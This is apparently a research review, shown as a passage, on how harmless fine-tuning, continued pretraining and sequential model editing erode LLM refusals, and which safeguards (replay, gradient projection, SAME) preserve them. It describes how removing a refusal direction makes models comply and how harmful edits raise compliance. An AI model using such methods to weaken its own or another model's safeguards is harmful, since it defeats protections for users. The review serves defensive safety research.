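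On XSTest, the edited model refused 16.1% of the harmless requests, compared with 17.8% for the unedited model. The difference is only a few requests, but it at least shows that the edit did not make the model noticeably more cautious.

Edits whose content is itself harmful raise compliance far more than harmless ones, often by tens of points when the same number of harmless edits has no measurable effect. *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (Hazra, Layek et al., 2024) found that the effect of harmful edits was usually strongest on other questions about the same topic.

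### False facts and true ones

Another limitation of the long series of edits from Wang and colleagues is that they use CounterFact, whose statements are deliberately false. Developers who update a model usually want to add true information, either to replace something outdated or to fill a gap.

This could make the measured effects too large. Locate-and-edit updates grow with the gap between the current and desired values, so overriding a fact the model strongly predicts may well require a bigger change than adding one where it has no strong prediction. Thousands of false statements might also affect a model's behaviour in ways that true statements would not. None of these studies tested either possibility directly by running matched sets of true and false edits and then measuring refusal.

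The ZsRE results come closest to a test with true facts. The edits teach the models the dataset's own answers to its questions, most of which are probably correct. After 1,000 edits, compliance rates were within noise of those of the unedited models. But Wang and colleagues did not test ZsRE at 2,000 edits, where CounterFact shows its clearest effect on Llama. Many of the answers may also be old facts that the models already knew, so these edits may not resemble a real update either.

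*WikiBigEdit* (2025) is a collection of real factual edits drawn from periodic changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and its pipeline can keep adding new ones. It tests only factual knowledge, so it can't show whether an edited model still refuses harmful requests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tests leading editing methods under more realistic conditions and finds that they perform much worse than they do on the usual benchmarks. The side effects it discusses are mainly worse performance on other tasks.

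Real updates may also involve far more edits than anyone has tested for refusal. WikiFactDiff, an older collection that *WikiBigEdit* treats as small, has about 20,000 changes from 2021 to 2023. The longest series from Wang and colleagues has 3,500 edits.

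## Why would harmless new knowledge disturb refusal at all?

Facts about radio standards or the locations of university headquarters contain nothing that encourages a model to help with crimes. Researchers have proposed several reasons why learning them might still weaken refusals, but they developed most of these explanations for supervised fine-tuning rather than for training on raw text or model editing.

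### Nothing in the loss protects refusal

*Unforgotten Safety* attributes the damage to catastrophic forgetting. It treats safety training as one task and the user's data as the next, and ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the user's data. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ be the loss on refusal data and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ the loss on the new material. A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the safety loss by about

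$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

The safety loss rises if the two gradients point in opposing directions, and nothing in the training lowers it again. If safety training has already brought this loss close to a minimum, $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is nearly zero, and the damage depends mostly on how far the weights move.

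*Unforgotten Safety* uses supervised fine-tuning, but results from training on raw text partly fit its explanation. When Li and Lee raised the learning rate of their LoRA adapter tenfold, toxic answers to Chinese prompts became ten times as common. Minder and colleagues kept compliance at about 2% by mixing in safety examples, which restores the missing safety term to the loss. This second result is weaker support than it seems, because extra refusal data should help under almost any explanation.

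Attributing the change to forgetting also comes close to restating the problem, because it doesn't explain why refusal would fade before other abilities. Li and Lee's model, for example, became more toxic in Chinese while its MMLU score rose.

### Refusal may depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that refusal might be especially fragile because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. This could be enough to make a model look safe, since even a base model usually continues "I cannot" as a refusal. But if later training makes another opening more likely, little remains to stop the harmful answer.

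Per-token KL divergence measures how deep the change goes. For a harmful request $x$ and the first tokens of an answer $y_{<t}$, it compares two models' predictions for the next token:

$$D_t = \sum_v P_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D_t$ is zero if the two models' predictions are identical. Suppose an answer can only start with "Sorry" or "Sure". If the tuned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% and the base model gives it 10%, $D_1$ is about 1.76. If both models then assign the same probabilities to the token after "Sorry", $D_2$ is zero.

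Djuhera and colleagues plotted this measure on the harmful requests in TeleHarm for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned on telecom questions. All three differed strongly from the base model in the first few tokens, then quickly came close to it. The researchers present this as token-level proof that telecom fine-tuning degrades safety.

The shape of the curves doesn't prove that, because an undamaged chat model should show the same shape if its safety training was shallow. The order of the curves is more informative. The model trained on 80 examples differed most from the base model, followed by those trained on 8,000 and 600,000. Their harmful-compliance rates on TeleHarm were 16%, 16% and 22%, so only the model trained on the largest dataset combined a smaller difference from the base model with more harmful compliance. Some of the early divergence may also come from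 learning to answer in a chat format, which is unrelated to refusal.

The plot covers only supervised fine-tuning and leaves out the two telecom models with continued pretraining. Question-answer pairs directly train how a model begins its answers. A standards document contains no such openings, so training on raw text can change them only indirectly. If shallow safety training were the full explanation, we would expect raw text to weaken refusals less per token than question-answer pairs do.

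### Where refusal sits inside the model

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the hidden states. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) is the usual reference, and Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, use the same method. They take the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, average it over harmful and harmless prompts separately, and subtract:

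$$r^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one refusal direction per layer $l$. Adding this direction to the hidden state makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes the model more likely to comply.

Refusal may depend on more than one direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports four to six directions in each of three models, and each direction could push compliance with harmless requests below 80%. But the researchers had trained those models with their own method, so ordinary chat models may have fewer.

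The compactness of the refusal mechanism does not by itself explain why harmless updates would disturb it. A compact mechanism is easy to break if an update changes it, but a random update is unlikely to change it much. Hidden states in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 entries, so a change in a random direction would on average have only 1/4,096 of its squared length along any one refusal direction. To weaken refusal, an update has to overlap with that direction more than chance would suggest, or be very large.

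Du and colleagues looked for such a change during supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten epochs on logical reasoning and general dialogue, recomputed the refusal direction at several checkpoints, and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first epoch. The drift was strong in the deeper layers of every model, though in Qwen2 it peaked in the middle layers.

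A rotated direction could still produce refusals, so drift alone doesn't show damage. Du and colleagues therefore added a penalty that kept the training examples' hidden states at their original positions along the refusal direction. A mild penalty reduced the drift and the harmful answers without hurting the model's task performance. This supports their explanation, although the penalty may also have limited other changes to the hidden states.

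The drift explanation for raw text is borrowed from this experiment, and the evidence for edits is nearly as indirect. Wang and colleagues impose a safety direction on each edit in their SAME method, but they don't track how refusal directions move under ordinary edits. They derive the safety direction from a linear map between hidden states for the same harmful question under two instructions, one to answer and one to refuse. The map explained more than 99.9% of the variance in new pairs, but both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so much of that fit may have little to do with refusal.

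### A pull back towards pretraining

If safety training is a thin layer on top of a much larger amount of pretraining, further training might bring back the older behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this tendency elasticity. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, summarise it as a force exerted by each dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ on which the model has trained:

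$$F_i \propto |\mathcal{D}_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{D}_i})$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the dataset's size, and the other factor is the change in the distance between the model's behaviour and that dataset. The pretraining dataset is far larger than the safety dataset, so the pull towards it should be much stronger. "Force" describes which way the behaviour moves. The new training doesn't include the old text, and no term in the new loss involves it.

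Bach and colleagues tested a version of this idea on individual examples. They computed the gradient norm of each example in Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, and fine-tuned separate models on 3,000 examples with high norms, with moderate norms, or picked at random. They then measured compliance on AdvBench and each model's KL divergence from its base and chat versions.

| Model | Training examples | Harmful compliance | Divergence from base | Divergence from chat |
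|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None (chat model) | 2.1% | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | High gradient | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate gradient | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (chat model) | 3.2% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High gradient | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradient | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

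The examples with high gradients did the most damage and left the models closest to their base versions. Even so, the worst Llama model had lost some refusals while staying far closer to the chat model than to the base model.

High-gradient examples might move the weights further. Bach and colleagues report that clipping large gradients wasn't enough to fix the problem, which suggests that gradient size isn't the only factor. They also compared the gradients with the direction from the chat weights back to the base weights. In parts of the last layer, high gradients aligned with this direction slightly better than moderate ones, but the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41), and the middle layers showed no effect. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so this result supports a pull towards the base model only if the comparison used the training step rather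 than the gradient.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports counter-evidence. When finished models were trained further on about 728 million tokens of harmless conversation, their misalignment rates stayed close to those at the end of post-training and did not return to the levels at the end of pretraining. However, this experiment measured misalignment rather than refusal, and it used conversations, which pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour less obviously than raw text does.

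Elasticity, a general pull back towards the base model, should show most clearly in training on raw text, which repeats the original pretraining task. Consistent with this, the *Primus* model began to complete text instead of following instructions, and Li and Lee's model lost most of the chat model's advantage over its base in English truthfulness. But Li and Lee's model gave toxic answers to English prompts at nearly the same rate as before, and elasticity should have raised that rate.

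### Lists, tables and short answers

The harm could also come from the form of the data. Djuhera and colleagues cite *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), which found that harmless examples written as lists, bullet points or mathematics can damage safety more than other harmless examples. The gradients from these examples resemble those from known harmful ones, so training on them moves the weights in similar directions. For example, a list of steps for configuring an antenna has the same layout as a list of steps for disabling one.

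Telecom documents are full of tables, lists and formulas, and Djuhera and colleagues conclude that format alone can cause damage. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of format. To do that, they would need to train one model on a set of facts in tables and another on the same facts in plain prose, then compare the models' refusals.

Bach and colleagues also blame format, but a different one. Their high-gradient examples were mostly classification and short factual questions, where the dataset's answers are a few words long and the chat model would normally write more. Lists and terse answers may both matter because they differ from the chat model's usual style, but the two explanations are distinct, since a long bulleted answer might have a harmful-looking gradient even if the model was likely to produce it.

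All of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. In raw text, the same tables appear outside a conversation, so a model may not learn to treat them as answers to requests.

### Edits that pile up

Locate-and-edit methods repeatedly change the same few matrices, which could cause problems even if each change is small. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) links the loss of general ability under ROME to the edited matrix moving away from its original state. The original ROME code could also do damage with a single edit. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), it sometimes produced a "disabling edit", a very large change after which GPT-J collapsed, while a corrected version made far smaller changes and avoided this.

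In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100 and tracked the norm (a measure of overall size) of the edited matrices. The norm rose with every update, reaching more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and twice its original value with AlphaEdit.

The size matters because each layer adds its output to a running total. If $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules in layer $l$, the final hidden state is

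$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l$$

A normalisation step then rescales the total, so when the edited layers contribute more, everything else counts for less. In the unedited model, layer 8 contributed about 1% of the combined norms of the feed-forward outputs. After the edits, its share was 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the edited layers together made up 85%. Refusals that depend on other layers could weaken as a result, along with the rest of the model's abilities.

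The editing methods also make the model more confident in each new fact than necessary. Llama-3-8B gave facts from its pretraining an average probability of 49%, but it gave edited facts 75% with AlphaEdit, 77% with MEMIT and 99% with a batched form of ROME. Stopping the optimisation as soon as the new fact became the most likely answer delayed the loss of general ability with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Limiting the growth of the norm in MEMIT preserved general ability for much longer. These interventions are good evidence that overfitting and norm growth damage general ability, but Gupta and colleagues did not test refusal.

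Over the longest series of edits that Wang and colleagues ran, compliance rose less under MEMIT than under NSE or AlphaEdit on both models. If norm growth also drove the loss of refusal, compliance should have risen most under MEMIT. However, the series stopped at 3,500 edits, so the norms may not have grown enough to matter.

Interference between edits doesn't explain the ranking much better. Specificity, which scores how well an edit leaves similar facts unchanged, roughly measures this interference. Wang and colleagues report the following results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

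| Editor | Specificity, 500 edits | Specificity, 2,000 edits | Change in harmful compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 86.4% | 75.1% | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 86.8% | 76.7% | +0.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1% | 60.6% | +8.7 |
| SAME | 78.6% | 67.0% | +0.6 |

AlphaEdit had the smallest fall in specificity over this range and the only clear rise in compliance. It had already disturbed many neighbouring facts by 500 edits, so the rise may be a delayed effect of that damage. But SAME ended at 67.0% specificity with almost no change in compliance, which shows that edits can disturb a lot of factual knowledge and leave refusals almost unchanged.

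Another possibility is that AlphaEdit's null-space projection steers its changes towards the keys of harmful requests. SAME protects such keys, and its flat compliance rate fits this idea, though SAME's safety direction could be responsible instead.

Much longer series of edits cause the model's general abilities to collapse. Suresh and Hariharan found that Llama-3-8B's score on XSTest held steady until about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits and then dropped sharply. By 10,000 edits, its MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The XSTest score combines refusals of unsafe requests with answers to safe ones, so a model that no longer understood its prompts would lose points on both.

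### Dose, domain and language

The explanations lead to different predictions about how much new material it takes to weaken refusals, which kind weakens them most, and whether the material's language matters. The table below omits the refusal direction because its existence alone doesn't predict any of these. The predictions are inferences from the mechanisms.

| Explanation | Dose | Domain | Language |
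|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Damage grows as the weights move | Any domain can cause it | Any language can cause it |
| Shallow safety training | A small dose can be enough | Matters if it changes how answers begin | Refusals may fail when answers open in a new language |
| Pull towards pretraining | Behaviour approaches the base model's, then levels off | Text like the pretraining data is worst | The model reverts in every language |
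| Data format | Depends on how many examples have a risky format | Lists, tables, mathematics or terse answers are worst | No effect by itself |
| Accumulating edits | Little happens at first, then ability breaks down | Any facts can cause it | No effect by itself |

Djuhera and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the effect of dataset size. They fine-tuned three chat models on telecom datasets of very different sizes. These are the models' harmful-compliance rates on DirectHarm4.

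| Model | Before | 80 examples | 8,000 examples | 600,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 12.9% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 17.5% | 18.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 26.6% | 26.3% | 34.5% |

The smallest dataset gave each model only about a dozen weight updates, yet compliance rose by 6 to 8 points. Using a hundred times as many examples made almost no further difference. This is more consistent with shallow safety training, and with the sharp early drift that Du and colleagues saw, than with steady forgetting, although the datasets also differ in content.

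Editing shows nearly the opposite pattern, with compliance hardly moving for the first 1,000 edits and rising later, if at all. Editing therefore probably damages refusal through a different mechanism from the first few steps of fine-tuning. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026) reports an editing method that delayed breakdown by a factor of more than four on average and made 20,877 single CounterFact edits without a clear decline. The raw-text experiments don't provide a comparable curve because each used essentially one amount of text.

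Format can't fully explain the effect of domain. CounterFact statements are single sentences without lists or mathematics, but editing in 2,000 of them with AlphaEdit still raised compliance. Forgetting can't explain most of the telecom models' compliance after continued pretraining, because they started as base models and had few refusals to forget.

Li and Lee's experiment is the only one here that bears on language. Toxicity rose only in Chinese, which fits shallow safety training if the chat model had learned safe openings mainly in English. But the model also switched from answering in English to answering in Chinese, which makes the rise hard to interpret. Measuring the original chat model's toxicity when it is told to reply in Chinese would help show whether it was ever safe in that language.

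## What keeps refusal intact while knowledge is being added?

A developer can protect refusals before adding knowledge, while adding it, or afterwards by repairing the model. Most tests of these safeguards involve supervised fine-tuning, and a few involve model editing. For training on raw text, the only evidence is one partial test and some repairs of telecom models that had already been trained.

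### Safety content in pretraining

If refusals are fragile because developers teach them last, a model that learns safe behaviour from the start might keep it longer. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a 1.7-billion-parameter model on this idea. They trained a classifier on 10,000 texts that GPT-4 had labelled for safety, then used it to filter 600 billion tokens of training text. Deleting every harmful page would also delete useful knowledge, such as the history of the Holocaust, so they had a language model rewrite harmful pages with context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

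Researchers turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, which they then turned into articles about ethics. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure avoids continuations that would make the tag likely.

These changes cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard language benchmarks held up, but the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. Maini and colleagues also report that a tag taught only during fine-tuning stops working after further training on harmless data, which supports teaching it early. But the moral reflections that Minder and colleagues inserted into pretraining gave no clear advantage after chemistry training. The two studies used different safety content, and Minder and colleagues did not include refusal dialogues on this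 scale, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

This safeguard requires a whole pretraining run, so a developer who starts from someone else's model can't use it. However, Maini and colleagues published their rewritten pages and refusal dialogues, which such a developer could mix into continued pretraining. This material might suit continued pretraining well because much of it is already ordinary running text.

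### Refusal data and replay

*Unforgotten Safety* has the widest comparison of safeguards that act during training. Two other studies, *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) and one by Bach and colleagues, tested some of the same methods on several tasks in a row. All three studies trained LoRA adapters on prompts and answers.

| Study | Main starting models | New material | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
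| *Unforgotten Safety* | Llama-2-7B, with the researchers' own safety training | School mathematics, sentiment labels or code, separately | 0.00005 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Medicine, then law, then code | 0.0002 |
| Bach and colleagues | Chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B | General instructions, then mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension | 0.0001 |

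The simplest safeguard is to mix refusal data into the new material. A refinement called Dark Experience Replay (DER) also stores the safety-trained model's logits for each harmful prompt, which are the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DER}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\,\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the store of prompts $x$ with their old logits $z$, $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reminder. An ordinary refusal example teaches the model which words to write. The logits also record how strongly the old model preferred those words to the alternatives.

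In *Unforgotten Safety*, the store held 5% as many examples as the new task, which came to 250 examples for mathematics. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate averaged over AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and HEx-PHI, then the score on the new task.

| Method | Mathematics: harm / score | Sentiment: harm / score | Code: harm / score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
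| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |

DER removed nearly all the harm but lowered performance on the new task by one to three points. However, the 66.0% starting point is unusually bad. Meta's own Llama 2-Chat complied with only 11% of DirectHarm4 requests after Lyu and colleagues gave it similar training. The model in *Unforgotten Safety* had learned to refuse from only 10,000 examples, half of them harmless prompts, so its refusals were probably easier to destroy than those of a commercial chat model.

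Much less refusal data may be enough. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, DER held compliance to 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50. When Djuhera and colleagues mixed 2,500 refusals into a telecom dataset of 600,000 questions and answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 8.5% of DirectHarm4 requests instead of 36.7%, and its telecom accuracy stayed at 38.7%.

DER may make models refuse too many harmless requests. After the mathematics run that included some harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model. *Unforgotten Safety* doesn't give the rate before fine-tuning, so some of that 14.4% may come from the original safety training.

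Guo and colleagues got a much worse result from mixing. Safety data made up 10% of each domain's training set, but Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score still fell from 91.4 to 64.8 after training on medicine, law and code. However, the score is the average of a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and an inverted bias score, so losing every refusal could lower it by at most 33.3 points. Without any safeguard it fell by 47.8 points, which means that truthfulness or bias must also have become much worse, and refusal data isn't meant to protect either.

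They also report refusal on its own, but only under an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens after each harmful request. The model with mixed-in safety data refused 49.3% of these requests, compared with 31.2% for the unprotected model. So mixing helped only modestly by this measure too, at least under attack.

There are two reasons to be careful with the SafeAnchor scores. Even if the other two parts were perfect, a composite of 91.4 would require a truthfulness score of at least 74, but Li and Lee measured 44.6 for the same model with their version of TruthfulQA. The paper also uses 91.4 as the starting refusal rate on 200 prompts, but 91.4% of 200 is 182.8, which is not a whole number of prompts.

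### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) doesn't replay old examples. It penalises changes to the weights that matter most for refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after safety training, and the Fisher information $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on the safety data are to that weight. The penalty for moving a weight with $F_i = 10$ is ten times the penalty for moving one with $F_i = 1$ by the same amount.

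The results are poor. In the table above, EWC left compliance at 44.8% after mathematics. It did much better after code, but the model scored only 8.5% on code, less than half the unprotected model's score, so EWC may have protected refusals partly by preventing the model from learning. Bach and colleagues found that EWC halved compliance on Qwen2.5-7B, from 36.7% to 17.4%, but hardly changed it on Llama-3.1-8B (44.2% to 40.2%). On HarmBench, another test, the Llama model complied slightly more often with EWC than without it. SafeAnchor's composite score was 52.1 with EWC and 43.6 without.

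One possible reason is that EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately. If refusal depends on particular combinations of weights, many small changes that each incur little penalty could still damage it.

Learning without Forgetting instead penalizes changes in the model's activations. During training on new material, the penalty keeps the model's last hidden states close to those of the original model on the same text. This needs no refusal data, which would make it easy to try with raw text. Its harm rates are low, but the mathematics score fell by more than four points. The harm rates may also be unreliable. *Unforgotten Safety* lists the same three rates for clean data and for data that is one-tenth harmful, so one set could be a copying error. With one-fifth harmful data, compliance jumped to 55.6%.

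### Gradient projection

Gradient projection changes the training step itself. A-GEM, the version in *Unforgotten Safety*, computes one gradient on the new material and another on stored safety examples. If their dot product is negative, an ordinary step would increase the safety loss, and A-GEM removes the part responsible:

$$g_{\text{new}} \leftarrow g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

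As an invented example, let $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 1)$ and $g_{\text{new}} = (2, -1)$. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so an ordinary step would increase both the second weight and the safety loss. The projection changes $g_{\text{new}}$ to $(2, 0)$, so the step changes only the first weight. The guarantee that the safety loss will not rise holds only for small steps and for the stored examples.

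A-GEM almost matched DER on harmless data and lost less performance on the new tasks. But when a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, A-GEM's compliance rate was 16.6%, compared with 2.3% for DER. This difference may not matter to a developer with clean medical text, but it probably does to one who trains on security articles scraped from the web.

Guo and colleagues protect several directions at once. From 500 safety examples they compute a Fisher matrix for each layer's adapter, which also captures how weights act together, and keep the main directions that account for 90% of its variance. About eight are enough, although the adapter on one attention matrix alone has 131,072 weights. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, each new gradient $g$ becomes

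$$\tilde g = (I - VV^\top)\,g$$

SafeAnchor relaxes this projection in layers that matter less for safety. It also penalises changes in the model's predictions on the safety examples and recomputes the directions after training on each domain. If refusals on a separate set of prompts fall by more than 5%, it runs 200 training steps with refusal data mixed in.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat after three domains | Safety score | Average domain score |
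|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Full SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the projection. Across five repeated runs, the extra refusal training ran after only 3 of the 15 domain updates. The full method took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary LoRA training. After two more domains, finance and science, SafeAnchor's model had a safety score of 81.6, compared with 24.9 for the unprotected model. Under the attack described above, SafeAnchor's model refused 78.4% of harmful requests, compared with 49.3% for the model trained with safety data mixed in. This last comparison is the most relevant here because it measures only refusal.

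### Leaving out the riskiest examples

Bach and colleagues found that examples with large gradients did the most damage, so their method drops them. For each batch, it discards examples with an unusually high or low loss, computes the gradient norm of each remaining example, and trains on those whose norms are closest to the median. By default it keeps 20% of the batch. The method uses no refusal data, but it increases computation by 51%.

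| Average over the training stages | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, no safeguard | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Harmful compliance, random examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Harmful compliance, moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Task score, no safeguard | 59.1 | 46.5 | 54.2 |
| Task score, moderate gradients | 60.9 | 46.4 | 58.1 |

If the random sample was the same size as the selected one, as in the paper's earlier experiments, then training on less data accounts for nearly half of the improvement on Llama and Qwen3. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients reduced compliance further, to 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but lowered task scores by one or two points.

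This method suits skills better than facts. A model can learn to solve school mathematics from a fifth of the examples, but it can't learn a drug interaction if the only example containing it is left out. The examples with large gradients are also the ones the model predicts badly, and these may well contain the new facts.

### Would these methods work with raw text?

None of the scores above comes from training on raw text. The closest test is the chemistry experiment by Minder and colleagues, in which adding 5% safety examples prevented the loss of refusals, but the chemistry samples may also have been questions and answers.

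Matching that 5% share in real continued pretraining would take a lot of refusal data. The telecom corpus of Maatouk and colleagues has about 2.7 billion tokens, so 5% would be 135 million tokens of refusals. Results with smaller shares suggest that far less could work, but they come from much shorter runs.

SafeAnchor has a different scaling problem, which is memory. Eight directions per layer take little memory to store for a small adapter. If a developer trained all the weights and still needed eight per layer, storing them would take eight times as much memory as the model itself. A-GEM needs only one additional gradient, so it looks more practical for full training, but it would have to keep refusals intact over many more steps.

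How well a safeguard works also depends on settings that vary between the studies. The highest learning rate in the table of set-ups is four times the lowest, and the learning rate mattered a great deal in Li and Lee's LoRA runs. The starting models had very different safety training, and the harm scores measure different things. We can compare two methods within one study, but the reported rates are little help in comparing safeguards across studies or predicting the rate after training on a billion tokens of medical papers.

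### SAME: protecting refusals during editing

SAME builds on AlphaEdit, but it changes both the target that an edit aims for and the directions that the edit may use.

The first step is to find a direction that leads towards refusal. Wang and colleagues took harmful questions from BeaverTails on which the model obeyed both an instruction to respond and an instruction to refuse. For each question they recorded the hidden state under each instruction at the last edited layer (layer 8 in Llama-3-8B), giving a "harmful" state $x_i$ and a "safe" state $y_i$. They then fitted a linear map $T(x) = Ax + b$ by minimising

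$$\sum_i \|y_i - T(x_i)\|^2$$

(The solution printed in the paper has $x$ and $y$ swapped, which would fit the map from safe to harmful. This is probably a slip in the notation, but anyone reimplementing the method should check it.)

For a hidden state $h$, the safety direction is the unit vector from $h$ towards its mapped version:

$$d(h) = \frac{T(h) - h}{\|T(h) - h\|}$$

SAME uses this direction twice. When it searches for a change $\Delta h$ that will make the model give the new answer $o^*$, it also rewards movement along $d$:

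$$\Delta h = \arg\max_{\Delta h}\;\log P_{h+\Delta h}(o^* \mid s, r) + \alpha\,\langle \Delta h,\, d(h)\rangle$$

When it computes the weight change, it adds another push along $d$ in the last edited layer. In the notation of the AlphaEdit formula, the change there is

$$\Delta_{\text{SAME}} = \Big(R + \frac{\beta}{2}\,d\Big)K_1^\top \tilde P\,(K_1K_1^\top \tilde P + K_pK_p^\top \tilde P + I)^{-1}$$

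For Llama, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the second push has length 0.25. The $\beta$ term is absent in the earlier edited layers.

The other difference from AlphaEdit is the new projector $\tilde P$, which Wang and colleagues build from 20,000 Wikipedia samples and from harmful questions that the original model answers safely. Edits must avoid the directions that either group uses heavily. In the earlier three-direction illustration, AlphaEdit stored the fact in a direction that Wikipedia never used. If harmful questions used that direction, SAME would protect it too, and the tiny model would have no room left for the edit. Real layers have thousands of directions, but each one that SAME protects leaves less room for new facts.

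#### Harmless edits

With SAME, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.0% to 12.6% of harmful requests through 2,500 CounterFact edits, compared with 12.3% before editing. With AlphaEdit, the rate peaked at 21.0%. SAME's advantage over MEMIT is less certain. After 2,500 edits, the rate was 14.9% with MEMIT and 12.6% with SAME. If the test had 700 prompts, that is a difference of 16 answers, which could be due to chance.

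The tradeoff with SAME is lower specificity on Llama. After 2,500 edits it scored 66.8%, below MEMIT (74.3%) and NSE (72.7%) but above AlphaEdit (62.3%). Qwen3-4B showed no such tradeoff, and SAME had the highest specificity of the four editors after 3,500 edits.

Qwen's compliance rate fell during that series, from 9.7% before editing to 5.8%. The drop is more than noise, but it may not be an improvement, because pushing a model towards refusal on every edit could also make it refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues don't report a test for that.

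The added computing time is small. For Qwen3-4B, fitting the map took 162 seconds and building the projector took 36 minutes, and each step is done only once. After that, 100 edits took 421 seconds with SAME and 419 seconds with AlphaEdit.

#### Harmful edits

Wang and colleagues also mixed harmful edits into CounterFact, such as one that makes the model answer "Yes" when asked whether it is racist. SAME gives weaker protection here, especially on Llama. The table shows compliance after 1,000 edits.

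| Share of harmful edits | Llama, MEMIT | Llama, AlphaEdit | Llama, SAME | Qwen3-4B, MEMIT | Qwen3-4B, AlphaEdit | Qwen3-4B, SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.4% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 25.9% | 45.0% | 21.1% | 10.9% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
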